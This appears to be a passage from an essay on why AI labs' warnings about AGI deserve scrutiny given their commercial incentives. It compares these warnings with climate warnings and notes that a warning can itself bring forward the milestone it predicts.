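OpenAI had conflicting interests. Until April 2026 it had a contractual reason to declare AGI, because doing so would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, but it did not. On the day of Huang's post, Pachocki published an essay arguing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing its models at full speed for much longer. A warning that would slow the speaker's own company deserves more trust than a sales pitch. But Astra had, in Luria's view, just put OpenAI back in the lead after about a year, and a leading company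 can benefit from an industry-wide slowdown that keeps rivals from catching up.

Thermometers recorded the warming despite doubt about the climate, so people could eventually check the companies' claims against the temperature record. Without an agreed test for AGI, listeners have less to check claims against and more reason to ask what a speaker stands to gain.

A warning can also speed up what it warns about. A warning that powerful AI is near can bring money and recruits to the companies building it, as Marcus complained. Oil companies have not attracted investors by warning that their fuel would soon overheat the planet, but climate change presents a weaker version of this problem. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn has argued that oil producers who expect strict limits may pump faster while they still can.

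A warning can change when a capability milestone arrives, which affects how people should judge correct forecasts as well as wrong ones. If the warning attracts investment that brings the milestone forward by a year, the forecast date may come true even though it would have been a year too early without that investment. A pause can also make a good forecast look wrong.
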